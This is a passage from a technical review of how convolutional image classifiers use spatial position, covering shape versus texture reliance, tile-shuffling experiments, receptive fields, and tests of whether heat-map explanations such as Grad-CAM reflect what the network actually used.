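| Intact | Intact | 74.10% |
| Positions shuffled | Positions shuffled | 74.07% |
| Positions shuffled | Intact | 73.74% |
| Intact | Positions shuffled | 23.49% |
| Filters shuffled | Filters shuffled | 67.56% |
| Intact | Filters shuffled | 1.04% |

A network that never had position information in these layers did as well as a normal one. But the normal network lost two thirds of its accuracy when the team shuffled positions only during testing. VGG-16 can therefore do this task without position information in its last layers, but it uses that information if it is available during training.

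Many disagreements about position come from confusing two kinds of evidence. Retraining a network without some information shows whether the remaining information is enough for the task. If a photograph contains several clues to the same class, a network that loses one can learn to rely on the others. Altering a network after training shows whether it depends on what the researchers removed. Explaining why a particular network classified a photograph as "Labrador" requires the second kind of evidence.

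The drop to 23.49% during testing shows that the network depends on intact positions, but it doesn't measure how much evidence those positions provided. Shuffled activations are unlike any the last layers were trained on, so these layers might misclassify images even if the original positions carried little information about the class.

Without the order of the filters, the normal network did no better than chance, and even the retrained one lost 6.5 points. Both networks lost less without position. This strongly supports the view that *which* filters fired matters more than *where* they fired, at least in the last layers of this network.

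The results for VGG-16 are less surprising given that CIFAR-100 photographs are only 32 pixels wide. The standard VGG-16 halves the grid four times before its last three convolutional layers, so those layers have only two by two cells to shuffle. Accuracy was still 71.44% with the last 54% of the layers shuffled, but fell to 57.05% with the last 77%. On full-sized ImageNet photographs, Fan and colleagues could shuffle far fewer layers. Shuffling positions in the last 6% of ResNet-50's layers lowered its accuracy from 75.47% to 74.68%, while shuffling them in the last 8% of VGG-16's layers raised its accuracy slightly, from 72.96% to 73.51%.

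They also trained an object detector with its last shared layer shuffled. Its mAP fell from 50 to 34, almost entirely because it placed the boxes badly. The share of predictions with the right class but a misplaced box doubled from 14.2% to 28.4%, while the share with the right class, regardless of the box, stayed at about 73%.

A network can also rely on the location of the whole object without becoming more accurate. When Islam and colleagues repeated their eight-pixel shifts on CIFAR-100 photographs, a normal ResNet-18 predicted the same class only 70.1% of the time. Training the network to produce similar pooled values for two different crops of the same photograph raised this figure to 85.6% and left accuracy unchanged at 72.6%.

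Classifiers can do some tasks with very little information about how the parts of an image are arranged. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes ResNet-50 classifiers that identify which image generator made a picture. When trained and tested on pictures that had been cut into tiles and reassembled in shuffled order, they were right 99.43% of the time with tiles 32 pixels wide and 92.49% of the time with tiles 8 pixels wide.

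### BagNets: classifying without the arrangement of parts

Recognising an object seems to require information about how its parts are arranged, such as where a bicycle's wheels are relative to its frame. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a classifier performs without this information. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace most of the 3×3 filters. This limits the receptive field in the last layer to 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the version.

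A BagNet computes class scores for each small patch separately and averages them over the photograph. It can respond to the arrangement of details inside a patch, but not to the arrangement of the patches. The name comes from "bag of words", a method that classifies a text by counting its words regardless of order. Brendel and Bethge point out that, for such a model, five unconnected wheels would be stronger evidence of a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

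A BagNet using patches 17 pixels wide ranked the correct class in its top five for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-pixel patches, it did so for 87.6%. Much of ImageNet can therefore be classified from small details, wherever they appear in the image.

A heat map for a BagNet, unlike one for an ordinary ResNet-50, marks the location of the evidence almost exactly, because each of a BagNet's scores comes from a small patch. The maps showed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding up their catch. In this case, the location explains much of the classification, since a viewer can look at the marked patch and see the fingers.

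Brendel and Bethge then looked for signs that ordinary networks work in a similar way. In one test, they used optimisation to synthesise scrambled versions of photographs, preserving each photograph's Gram matrices, and with them its local patterns, but not its overall layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the originals to 79.4% on the scrambled versions, although people find many of these hard to recognise.

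Another test hid patches of a photograph, first one at a time and then all together. If the network adds up evidence from separate places, the combined effect should equal the sum of the separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image. The method for synthesising scrambled images didn't work on ResNets.

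The accuracy of BagNets helps show what information is needed to classify ImageNet images, but finding out what ordinary networks use requires testing them directly. Those tests suggest that VGG-16 resembles a BagNet much more closely than deeper networks do.

### The texture-bias dispute

A texture, such as fur or elephant skin, looks much the same wherever one samples it, so a classifier can recognise it without knowing where each part is, whereas an object's shape depends on how its parts are arranged. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They then had people and networks classify the images into 16 categories.

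Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 classified the cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant".

Geirhos and colleagues traced this preference to the training data. They repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. This network classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. Its top-five accuracy on the repainted photographs was 79.0%, compared with 92.9% for a normal ResNet-50 on normal photographs. In the same comparison, the accuracy of the BagNet with nine-pixel patches fell from 70.0% to 10.0%. A convolutional network can therefore learn to use larger arrangements if small details are not enough.

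The claim that convolutional networks are biased towards texture was very influential, but later work found several problems with the test. Its images show which clue determines the network's answer when shape and texture conflict, whereas in an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the shape and the fur are a cat's. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more area than the shape. Some texture images contained shapes, and the human participants answered by clicking on outline icons.

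The shape preference percentage also doesn't show how often a network recognises shapes or textures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two imaginary networks. One recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures, and the other recognises 80% and 20%. Both get a shape preference of 80%, although the second recognises ten times as many of each. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all of ImageNet's classes, the top answer matched the shape in 4% of these images, the texture in 21%, and neither in the rest.

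### Shuffling tiles of the photograph

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicting clues by removing one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the tiles. A three-by-three grid gives tiles about 75 pixels wide, which often leave a head or a wheel in one piece. A six-by-six grid gives tiles about 37 pixels wide and cuts through many of these parts.

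They used 800 photographs in 16 categories and tested 20 people, who saw each image for a fifth of a second. The networks had not been trained for the tiles as such, so this is a test of what they use. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

| | Three-by-three tiles | Six-by-six tiles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% |
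| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% |
| Vision transformer from CLIP | 96% | 76% |

The standard ResNet-50 still classified photographs fairly well when Burgert and colleagues shuffled large pieces of them, but it failed on most photographs when the pieces were half as wide. It kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture instead. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the arrangement of details within parts of an object, and are not inherently biased towards texture.

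The same ResNet-50 architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when its training used modern methods, with stronger regularisation and more varied alterations of the training photographs. ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network, did about as well as the plain vision transformer. Being convolutional therefore does not determine how much a classifier depends on local arrangement. EfficientNet's 24% shows that modern training is not always enough to preserve accuracy.

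These figures call for some caution. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if its probability exceeded 50%. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50's figure for small tiles rose from 28% to 36%. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between tiles, which could cause errors. In addition, some modern training methods alter photographs in ways that resemble the test.

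BagNets show that patches 33 pixels wide contain enough evidence to classify most of ImageNet, and a patch of that size fits inside a 37-pixel tile. Much of that evidence should therefore survive the shuffling, yet the standard ResNet-50 mostly failed. It may have been using relations that extend beyond one tile, or the new edges between tiles may have disrupted its filters, since most 33-pixel windows cross a cut.

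The results also depend on how the images are scrambled. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) found that most of the networks it tested classified shuffled tiles well, but VGG and Inception networks did not. VGG-16 was the network that most resembled a BagNet when the scrambled images had smooth, synthesised textures, but VGG networks do badly when the images consist of tiles with hard edges.

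Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, dispute the comparison of shape with texture. A shuffled photograph may simply have lost more information about its category than a smoothed one has. They therefore measured the damage separately from the networks, using a fixed set of image statistics. For each alteration they computed the ratio J of the differences between categories to the differences within them:

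damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

If the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. They warped the photographs along a grid, which avoids the sharp edges created by shuffling tiles, and blurred them to remove texture. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

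This conclusion depends on how Jiang and colleagues measured damage. Their image statistics record which region of the picture each pattern is in, so moving a pattern may count as damage even if the picture's category remains obvious. That would make warping look more destructive than it is, and networks that tolerate warping look less dependent on shape than they are. Arrangement still mattered in their results, as did the detail that blurring removes. At one typical setting, ResNet-50 kept 72% of its accuracy after warping and 64% after blurring.

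### Scrambling features instead of pixels

Cutting up a photograph damages its parts as well as their arrangement. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, separated these effects by scrambling a hidden layer. They first trained a network with small receptive fields, as narrow as 11 pixels, and froze its weights. They then trained a second network, which could combine evidence from the whole picture, on the first network's feature maps. Scrambling the cells of these maps before they reach the second network changes only the arrangement of the detected details.

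The team used three collections: photographs of animals, ImageNet, and black-and-white sketches, which have no texture. The second network improved accuracy a little on the photographs and a lot on the sketches. When they trained it on scrambled cells, the improvement disappeared for both collections of photographs and shrank for the sketches, so the second network's advantage came largely from how the cells were arranged.

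They also scrambled the cells of normally trained networks during testing. Accuracy fell slightly on the animals, very sharply on the sketches, and by an intermediate amount on ImageNet. Swapping only neighbouring cells reduced accuracy much less. This eases the concern that scrambling lowers accuracy merely by producing unfamiliar activations, because if any scrambling were enough to disrupt the network, small swaps should have done more damage.

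The differences within ImageNet were just as large. With receptive fields 11 pixels wide, some classes kept 91% of their score after scrambling and others only 5%. Scrambling did the least harm to classes such as zebras, brain coral and rapeseed, which all have distinctive surface patterns, and the most to classes such as water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts. Burgert and colleagues likewise found that shuffling tiles did unusually little harm to zebras, corn and guacamole. A single figure for how much a network relies on arrangement therefore leaves out large differences between classes.

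These arrangements were mostly small. A receptive field 47 pixels wide covers about 4% of the picture, and widening it further brought little improvement, even for sketches. Farahat and colleagues found no evidence that the networks had learned the overall shape of an object. This agrees with the finding that the standard ResNet-50 tolerated scrambling into large tiles but not into small ones.

### The same tiles, two different objects

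These experiments all remove arrangement, but Doshi, Konkle and colleagues made it the only clue in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used a diffusion model to generate 16 square tiles that show one object, such as a wolf, in one order and another object, such as an elephant, in a different order. A classifier that ignores the tiles' arrangement cannot tell the two pictures apart.

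A network scored only if it recognised both pictures in a pair. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about 1% of the time, and BagNets stayed near that level. A vision transformer trained on labelled ImageNet photographs scored 23.6%, while a SigLIP transformer of the same size, trained to match pictures with text, scored 77.8%. The two had similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.4% and 75.0%, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses the arrangement of large parts.

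Training on repainted photographs had made ResNet-50 choose shape over texture, but it brought little or no improvement on this test. Doshi and colleagues note that a network can come to prefer shape by getting worse at recognising texture, without getting any better at combining distant parts.

A classifier that recognises a scrambled photograph may still use the arrangement of parts when the image is intact. CLIP's transformer kept 76% of its accuracy on small shuffled tiles, as much as people did, and models trained in a similar way were among the best at anagrams. The anagram scores may not carry over to convolutional networks or to photographs, because the best networks were transformers and the pictures were generated paintings.

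An anagram also shows that a heat map can leave out how the tiles of an image relate to each other. Suppose a map highlights the same tile in both pictures, once for "wolf" and once for "elephant". The tile contains the same pixels each time, so the different answers must come from its relation to the other tiles.

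## Whether the highlighted place is where the evidence came from

A visual anagram shows that a heat map can mark the right tile without showing what mattered about it. Many heat maps may also mark the wrong place. Grad-CAM and its relatives enlarge a grid of values from a hidden layer, often only 7 or 14 cells wide, so that each cell's value is assigned to the square of pixels in the same position. This is accurate only if those pixels produced the cell's activations, and the network's design doesn't guarantee that they did.

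### How much of the photograph one cell can depend on

The formula for the width of a receptive field also works one layer at a time, which makes it easier to see how fast the field grows:

r(l) = r(l − 1) + (k(l) − 1) · j(l − 1)

j(l) = j(l − 1) · s(l)

Here r is the width of the receptive field, k the filter width, s the stride, and j the distance in pixels between neighbouring cells. Both r and j start at 1. VGG-16 has five blocks of three-pixel filters that move one cell at a time, and a pooling layer that halves the grid after each block. Every halving doubles j, so a filter adds 2 pixels to the receptive field in the first block but 32 in the fifth. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, the last convolutional layer of each later block has these widths:

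| Block | Grid | Square under one cell | Receptive field | Share of the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 × 112 | 2 pixels | 14 pixels | 0.4% |
| 3 | 56 × 56 | 4 pixels | 40 pixels | 3% |
| 4 | 28 × 28 | 8 pixels | 92 pixels | 17% |
| 5 | 14 × 14 | 16 pixels | 196 pixels | 77% |

The last column is for a cell in the middle of the grid. Such a cell in the fifth block can depend on about three quarters of the photograph, but a heat map shows its value on a square that covers 0.5% of it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* lists far wider receptive fields for some newer networks, such as 1,311 pixels for Inception v3 and 1,507 for ResNet-152.

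The same source gives a formula for the centre of each receptive field, and here the result favours heat maps. If we number cells and pixels from zero, cell u in VGG-16's fifth block has its centre at pixel 16u + 7.5, which is exactly the middle of the square that the heat map colours for that cell. Enlarging the grid therefore puts each value at the centre of the region it could have come from. This leaves open how much of the evidence lies near that centre.

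### Influence concentrates near the centre

Luo and colleagues, who found that a pixel's influence follows a bell curve, explain the shape by counting paths. Take three layers of three-pixel filters in one dimension, with all weights equal to 1 and no ReLU. One unit in the third layer depends on seven pixels. The number of paths from each pixel to the unit is

1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

The three central pixels have 19 of the 27 paths, and the two outermost have one each. With more layers the counts approach a normal distribution, whose standard deviation for n layers of filters of width k is

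σ = √( n(k² − 1) / 12 )

With three-pixel filters, 6 layers give a receptive field of 13 pixels and a σ of 2, while 24 layers give a field of 49 pixels and a σ of 4. So as a network gets deeper, the influential part of the field covers more pixels but a smaller share of the field.

The proof covers equal or random weights, so Luo and colleagues also measured trained networks. In a ResNet that labels the parts of street scenes, the top layer had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels across, but the region with real influence was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 afterwards. Another ResNet, used on the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, had a theoretical receptive field 74 pixels across, yet a central unit's influence did not fill the image even after training.

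This partly justifies the enlarged heat map, because its bright spots are centred in roughly the right places. But they look far more precise than they are. Neighbouring cells in the street-scene network are 16 pixels apart, so the region that influences a cell is about nine times as wide as the square a heat map would show for it. The bell curve also describes influence in general, not in a particular photograph.

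### Checking individual cells

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, looked for the pixels that single cells depend on. Their method changes a photograph in up to 500 small steps, each pushing all the activations in one chosen cell towards zero. The pixels that changed most form the cell's map. In a photograph of a bear, some cells in ResNet-101's 7 × 7 grid depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. In face-recognition networks, the cells of a shallower network depended on pixels in or near their own squares of the image. In two deeper networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face.

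Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarged maps are unreliable for deep networks. They illustrate this with a few pictures but don't count how often a cell's evidence lies outside the place it highlights. Also, the pixels that are easiest to change to erase an activation may not be the ones that produced it.

The assumption matters even more in *prototype networks*, where the location is presented as part of the reasoning. Such a network compares each cell with stored examples from training photographs and bases its classification on the best matches. The explanation for the label "blue jay" can then be that one part of the photograph resembles the head of a blue jay from the training set. The usual picture is an enlarged grid of the similarities, with a box around the highest values.

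Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, object that in most published networks of this kind every cell depends on the entire photograph. VGG-19 had the lowest average they found, with each cell depending on about 70% of the photograph. They also point out that swapping the rows and columns of the hidden grid would mean its cells no longer matched positions in the photograph. The network could still find the same best matches, since it searches all the cells, but it would draw the boxes in the wrong places.

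Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested such boxes on photographs of birds. They altered only the pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that would most reduce the similarity inside it. If the box contained all the evidence, the similarity could not change. In one example it fell by 75%, and in another the box moved to a different part of the picture. This shows that pixels outside the box can affect the match. It doesn't measure how much the original background contributed, because the changes were chosen to lower the similarity.

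One remedy is to change the network. Carmichael and colleagues limit the receptive fields, as BagNets do, and draw each cell's value over the whole region that could have affected it. Sacha and colleagues keep the wide receptive fields but train the network to give similar matches when everything outside the highlighted area is hidden. Neither approach helps explain a network that is already in use.

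### Position from the edge of the picture

An activation can depend on more than the image's pixels. Most convolutional layers use *zero padding*, which surrounds their input with a border of zeros so that the grid doesn't shrink. Suppose a three-by-three filter has nine weights of 1, and every pixel of a white image is also 1. The filter's activation is 9 in the interior, but 6 along an edge and 4 in a corner, where part of its window covers the zeros. The feature map therefore shows where the borders are, even though the image is uniform. Each further layer can carry this signal closer to the middle.

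Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much position information this creates. They froze VGG-16 and ResNet-152 networks already trained on ImageNet, then trained a single small layer, without padding, on their hidden activations. For every photograph, the layer had to output the same picture, which brightened from left to right. It could do this only if the activations encoded each cell's position.

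The small layer's output had a rank correlation with the ramp of 0.01 when it was given only the photographs, 0.74 when given VGG-16's activations, and 0.93 when given ResNet-152's. On blank white images, which contain no clue to position, the correlation was 0.87 for VGG-16 and 0.99 for ResNet-152. Position was also easier to read from deeper layers, with the correlation rising from 0.10 for VGG-16's first block to 0.66 for its fifth.

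Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation on photographs from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of this drop may have occurred because the weights came from a network trained with padding. But when the small layer was used without VGG-16, adding padding to it raised its correlation from 0.01 to 0.27. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), a later study by the same group, reports that networks without padding cannot encode position at all, and that position information helps in some tasks and hurts in others.

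Padding explains how positional information can remain after global pooling, and it also limits what a heat map can show. If a filter responds to blue only near the top of a photograph, its activation depends on the blue pixels and their distance from the border, but a heat map can mark only the pixels. The experiment shows that the activations contain this positional information, though a classifier may make little use of it.

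### Heat on pixels the network cannot use

It is hard to prove a heat map wrong when no one knows which pixels the network used. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, avoided this problem by building a network that could not use the bottom of the photograph. They removed the final pooling layer of VGG-16 and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine of the fourteen rows in the last grid to the fully connected layers.

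Only the top five rows could then affect a class score. By the arithmetic above, the centre of the fifth row is about 72 pixels from the top, and its receptive field reaches another 98 pixels down. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the photograph, therefore have no effect on the output. The trained network still ranked the correct class in its top five for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network with no weights blocked.

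The team tested it on two sets of 100 pictures with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. They made the first set by joining two photographs and the second with an image generator. For each heat map they computed

μ = ‖map in the unusable part‖ / ‖whole map‖

where ‖ ‖ is again the norm. A correct map scores 0, and a map that is equally bright everywhere scores 49%.

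| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

All of these methods except HiResCAM give each filter a single weight and apply it to every cell. Suppose a filter has an activation of 2 in an upper cell, where the gradient is 1, and an activation of 4 in a lower cell, where the gradient is 0 because the connection is blocked. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies both activations by it, which gives 1 for the upper cell and 2 for the lower one, so the cell that the network can't use is brighter. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which gives 2 for the upper cell and 0 for the lower one.

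HiResCAM gets a perfect score but errs in the opposite direction. Its values are zero in all nine blocked rows, so the enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the photograph, although only the bottom 24% has no effect. More than a third of the photograph can influence the classifier's score but can never be highlighted. Even when the cell values are correct, enlarging the grid can put them over the wrong pixels.

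Grad-CAM's error depends on the network treating cells differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the error occurs in a small untrained network with blocked weights, where Grad-CAM is expected to highlight every patch that isn't black if the network has more than 20 filters. But in a network that ends in global average pooling, such as ResNet-50, a filter's gradient is the same in every cell of the last layer, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. Only the error from enlarging the grid remains.

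### Tracing each cell to its own pixels

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (May 2026), Kim, Han and Kwak proposed a remedy that works on existing networks. For each cell, they compute which pixels in the given photograph produced its activations, wherever those pixels are. They call the result the cell's *instance-specific effective receptive field*.

The method treats all the filters' activations in a cell as one vector. Before the ReLU, the vector v(j) of cell j is a sum of parts v(i → j), one from each cell i in the layer below. The *sharing ratio* measures how much of v(j) each part supplies:

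μ(i → j) = v(i → j) · v(j) / ‖v(j)‖²

The ratios for a cell add up to 1. The cell's pixel map is the average of the maps of the cells below it, weighted by these ratios. The calculation starts at the photograph, where each pixel's map is just that pixel, and moves up one layer at a time.

Suppose v(j) is (3, 4), with one lower cell supplying (3, 0) and another (0, 4). The ratios are 9/25 and 16/25, or 0.36 and 0.64. If the first cell's map lies entirely on a dog's ear and the second's is half on the ear and half on the collar, then 68% of cell j's map is on the ear and 32% on the collar, regardless of cell j's position in the grid.

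To explain a class, the method computes a weighted sum of the maps of all the cells in the last layer. Each cell's weight is its Grad-CAM value for that class minus its average value over all classes, with negative results set to zero. The method corrects where a cell's value appears on the photograph, but the weights still come from Grad-CAM's averaged gradients, so they could misrepresent which cells matter in a network with blocked cells.

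Kim and colleagues tested it on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. One version traces the shares to the pixels, while another stops at a 28 × 28 grid and enlarges it. In the table, "peak" is how often the brightest point fell on the object, and "on object" is the share of the attribution inside the outline. Fidelity measures agreement with the network's behaviour, and instability measures how much the map changes when the input changes slightly.

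| Network and method | Peak | On object | Fidelity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 0.945 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.583 |
| VGG-16, LayerCAM (28 × 28) | 0.865 | 0.435 | 0.199 | 0.423 |
| VGG-16, sharing ratios (28 × 28) | 0.948 | 0.566 | 0.206 | 0.406 |
| VGG-16, sharing ratios (pixels) | 0.925 | 0.561 | 0.069 | 0.099 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.946 | 0.424 | 0.128 | 0.757 |
| ResNet-50, LayerCAM (28 × 28) | 0.941 | 0.423 | 0.135 | 0.486 |
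| ResNet-50, sharing ratios (28 × 28) | 0.952 | 0.579 | 0.142 | 0.375 |
| ResNet-50, sharing ratios (pixels) | 0.953 | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.104 |

Grad-CAM's brightest point was already on the object about 95% of the time, so enlarging a coarse grid is usually good enough for finding the object. Tracing the pixels mostly improved the rest of the map. In ResNet-50, it raised the share of attribution on the object from 42% to 58%, though a map more concentrated on the object doesn't necessarily show more accurately where the evidence came from.

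Finer detail did not, however, make the maps agree better with the network, at least by the fidelity index. The 28 × 28 version, which still enlarges a grid, though a finer one, scored only slightly higher than Grad-CAM and LayerCAM on both networks. The version that traces everything to the pixels was far more stable but had lower fidelity than Grad-CAM on both networks.

The mismatch between cells and pixels is worse in vision transformers. Their attention layers mix information from distant patches early on, so a patch's position is soon a poor indicator of where its contents came from. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a sparse-autoencoder direction that they labelled "despair" was most active on an irrelevant background patch, while the traced evidence was a heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the picture.

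## Testing whether heat maps reflect the network

Tracing each cell to its own pixels made heat maps more stable but lowered their score for agreement with the network. It is hard to decide which result matters more because there is no independent record of what the network used. In an example from *Saliency Maps*, VGG-16 gave the label "greyhound" to a photograph of a dog with a book, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted only the area of the book. The map may be wrong, or the network may have used something near the book, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

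To test heat maps, researchers have randomised the network's weights, removed the pixels that a map highlights, and trained networks to rely on a cue they chose. In each case, they checked whether the map or the network responded as it should.

### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They replaced its weights with random numbers, starting at the class scores and working down in 17 steps until no learned weights were left. After each step they drew a new map for the same photograph and compared it with the original map. In a second version they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

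Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomised. Maps from guided backpropagation, and from its product with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when the whole network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the values were unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random.

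The outline remains because, with a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the pixel's own value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 1, and the trained network's gradients are 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. The products are 0, 0, 0.18 and −0.4. With random gradients of −0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.2, the products are 0, 0, −0.27 and 0.2. In both cases, a map that ignores signs is dark on the first two pixels and bright on the last two.

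Convolution can also produce outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues examined a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient is the same throughout a uniform area but different along edges, where some ReLUs are on and others off. The gradient map therefore looks like the output of an edge detector, so a map that traces a bird is weak evidence that the network used the bird.

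In their other test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. It did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had determined the answer. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these images make the test unfair. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a random network and a trained one may both highlight it, and both maps may be right. They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image contained two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for an untrained ResNet-18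 but only the espresso for the trained one.

So guided backpropagation does depend on the weights, at least in some tasks. But for ordinary photographs with one large object, its map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomising a network's weights can rank heat-map methods differently from altering the image. When they blurred the most highlighted patches of a photograph, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) identified patches that mattered to the network much better than gradient maps or integrated gradients did. But guided backpropagation did worse than gradient maps and integrated gradients when they randomised the weights.

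Part of the explanation lies in how the test compares maps. A common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), includes this factor for each patch of two maps A and B:

(2σ(A, B) + C) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C)

Here σ(A, B) is the covariance of the two maps, σ(A)² and σ(B)² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the map seems to have changed completely. A method that drew random speckles would therefore get an excellent score, and gradient maps may score well partly because they are speckled.

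Randomising the upper layers also changes the network less than it seems to. ResNets have *skip connections*, which copy a layer's activations past the layers that follow. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar. Even without skip connections, strong activations tend to remain influential. If one activation is ten times another and both get random weights from the same bell curve, the weaker one contributes more only about 6% of the time.

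Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to the weights at all, but not which of two responsive methods is better.

### Removing the highlighted pixels

Most comparisons of heat maps now test a trained network by removing pixels. In a *deletion* test, the researcher replaces the most highlighted pixels first, for example with grey, and records how the class probability falls. The score is the area under that curve, and a smaller area is better. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 as each further quarter of the pixels is replaced, the area is 0.21. If another map's order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is 0.54. An *insertion* test starts from a blank image and adds the most highlighted pixels first, so a larger area is better.

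A photograph full of grey holes is unlike the network's training images, which may be why the probability falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a normal ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on photographs damaged in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, so the first network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar.

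Their test, ROAR (*remove and retrain*), therefore has four steps:

1. Draw a heat map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most highlighted pixels, from 10% to 90% of the image, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the map found the useful pixels.

On all three photo datasets, removing the pixels highlighted by the gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Ordinary SmoothGrad was also no better than random. Two of its variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their average.

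Later work suggests that the test partly measures the shape of the highlighted area, so these results may be weaker evidence against some of the best-known methods than they seem. When a map highlights scattered pixels, removing them leaves neighbours that contain nearly the same information. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two successful variants tended to remove whole objects. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from bird photographs without using a heat map. After half the pixels were removed at random, a retrained network was right 71.0% of the time, compared with 28.2% after one random rectangle of the same total size was removed.

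They then blurred real heat maps, which improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the score on ROAD, a newer variant of the test, in 78 of 81. The blur uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the network. A smooth map can therefore score better than a speckled one without being more informative about the network.

Like the experiments that retrained networks on shuffled positions, ROAR measures what information remains, not what the original network used. Song and colleagues give an example with two pixels where only the first determines the label. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a perfect score, regardless of which pixel the network relies on.

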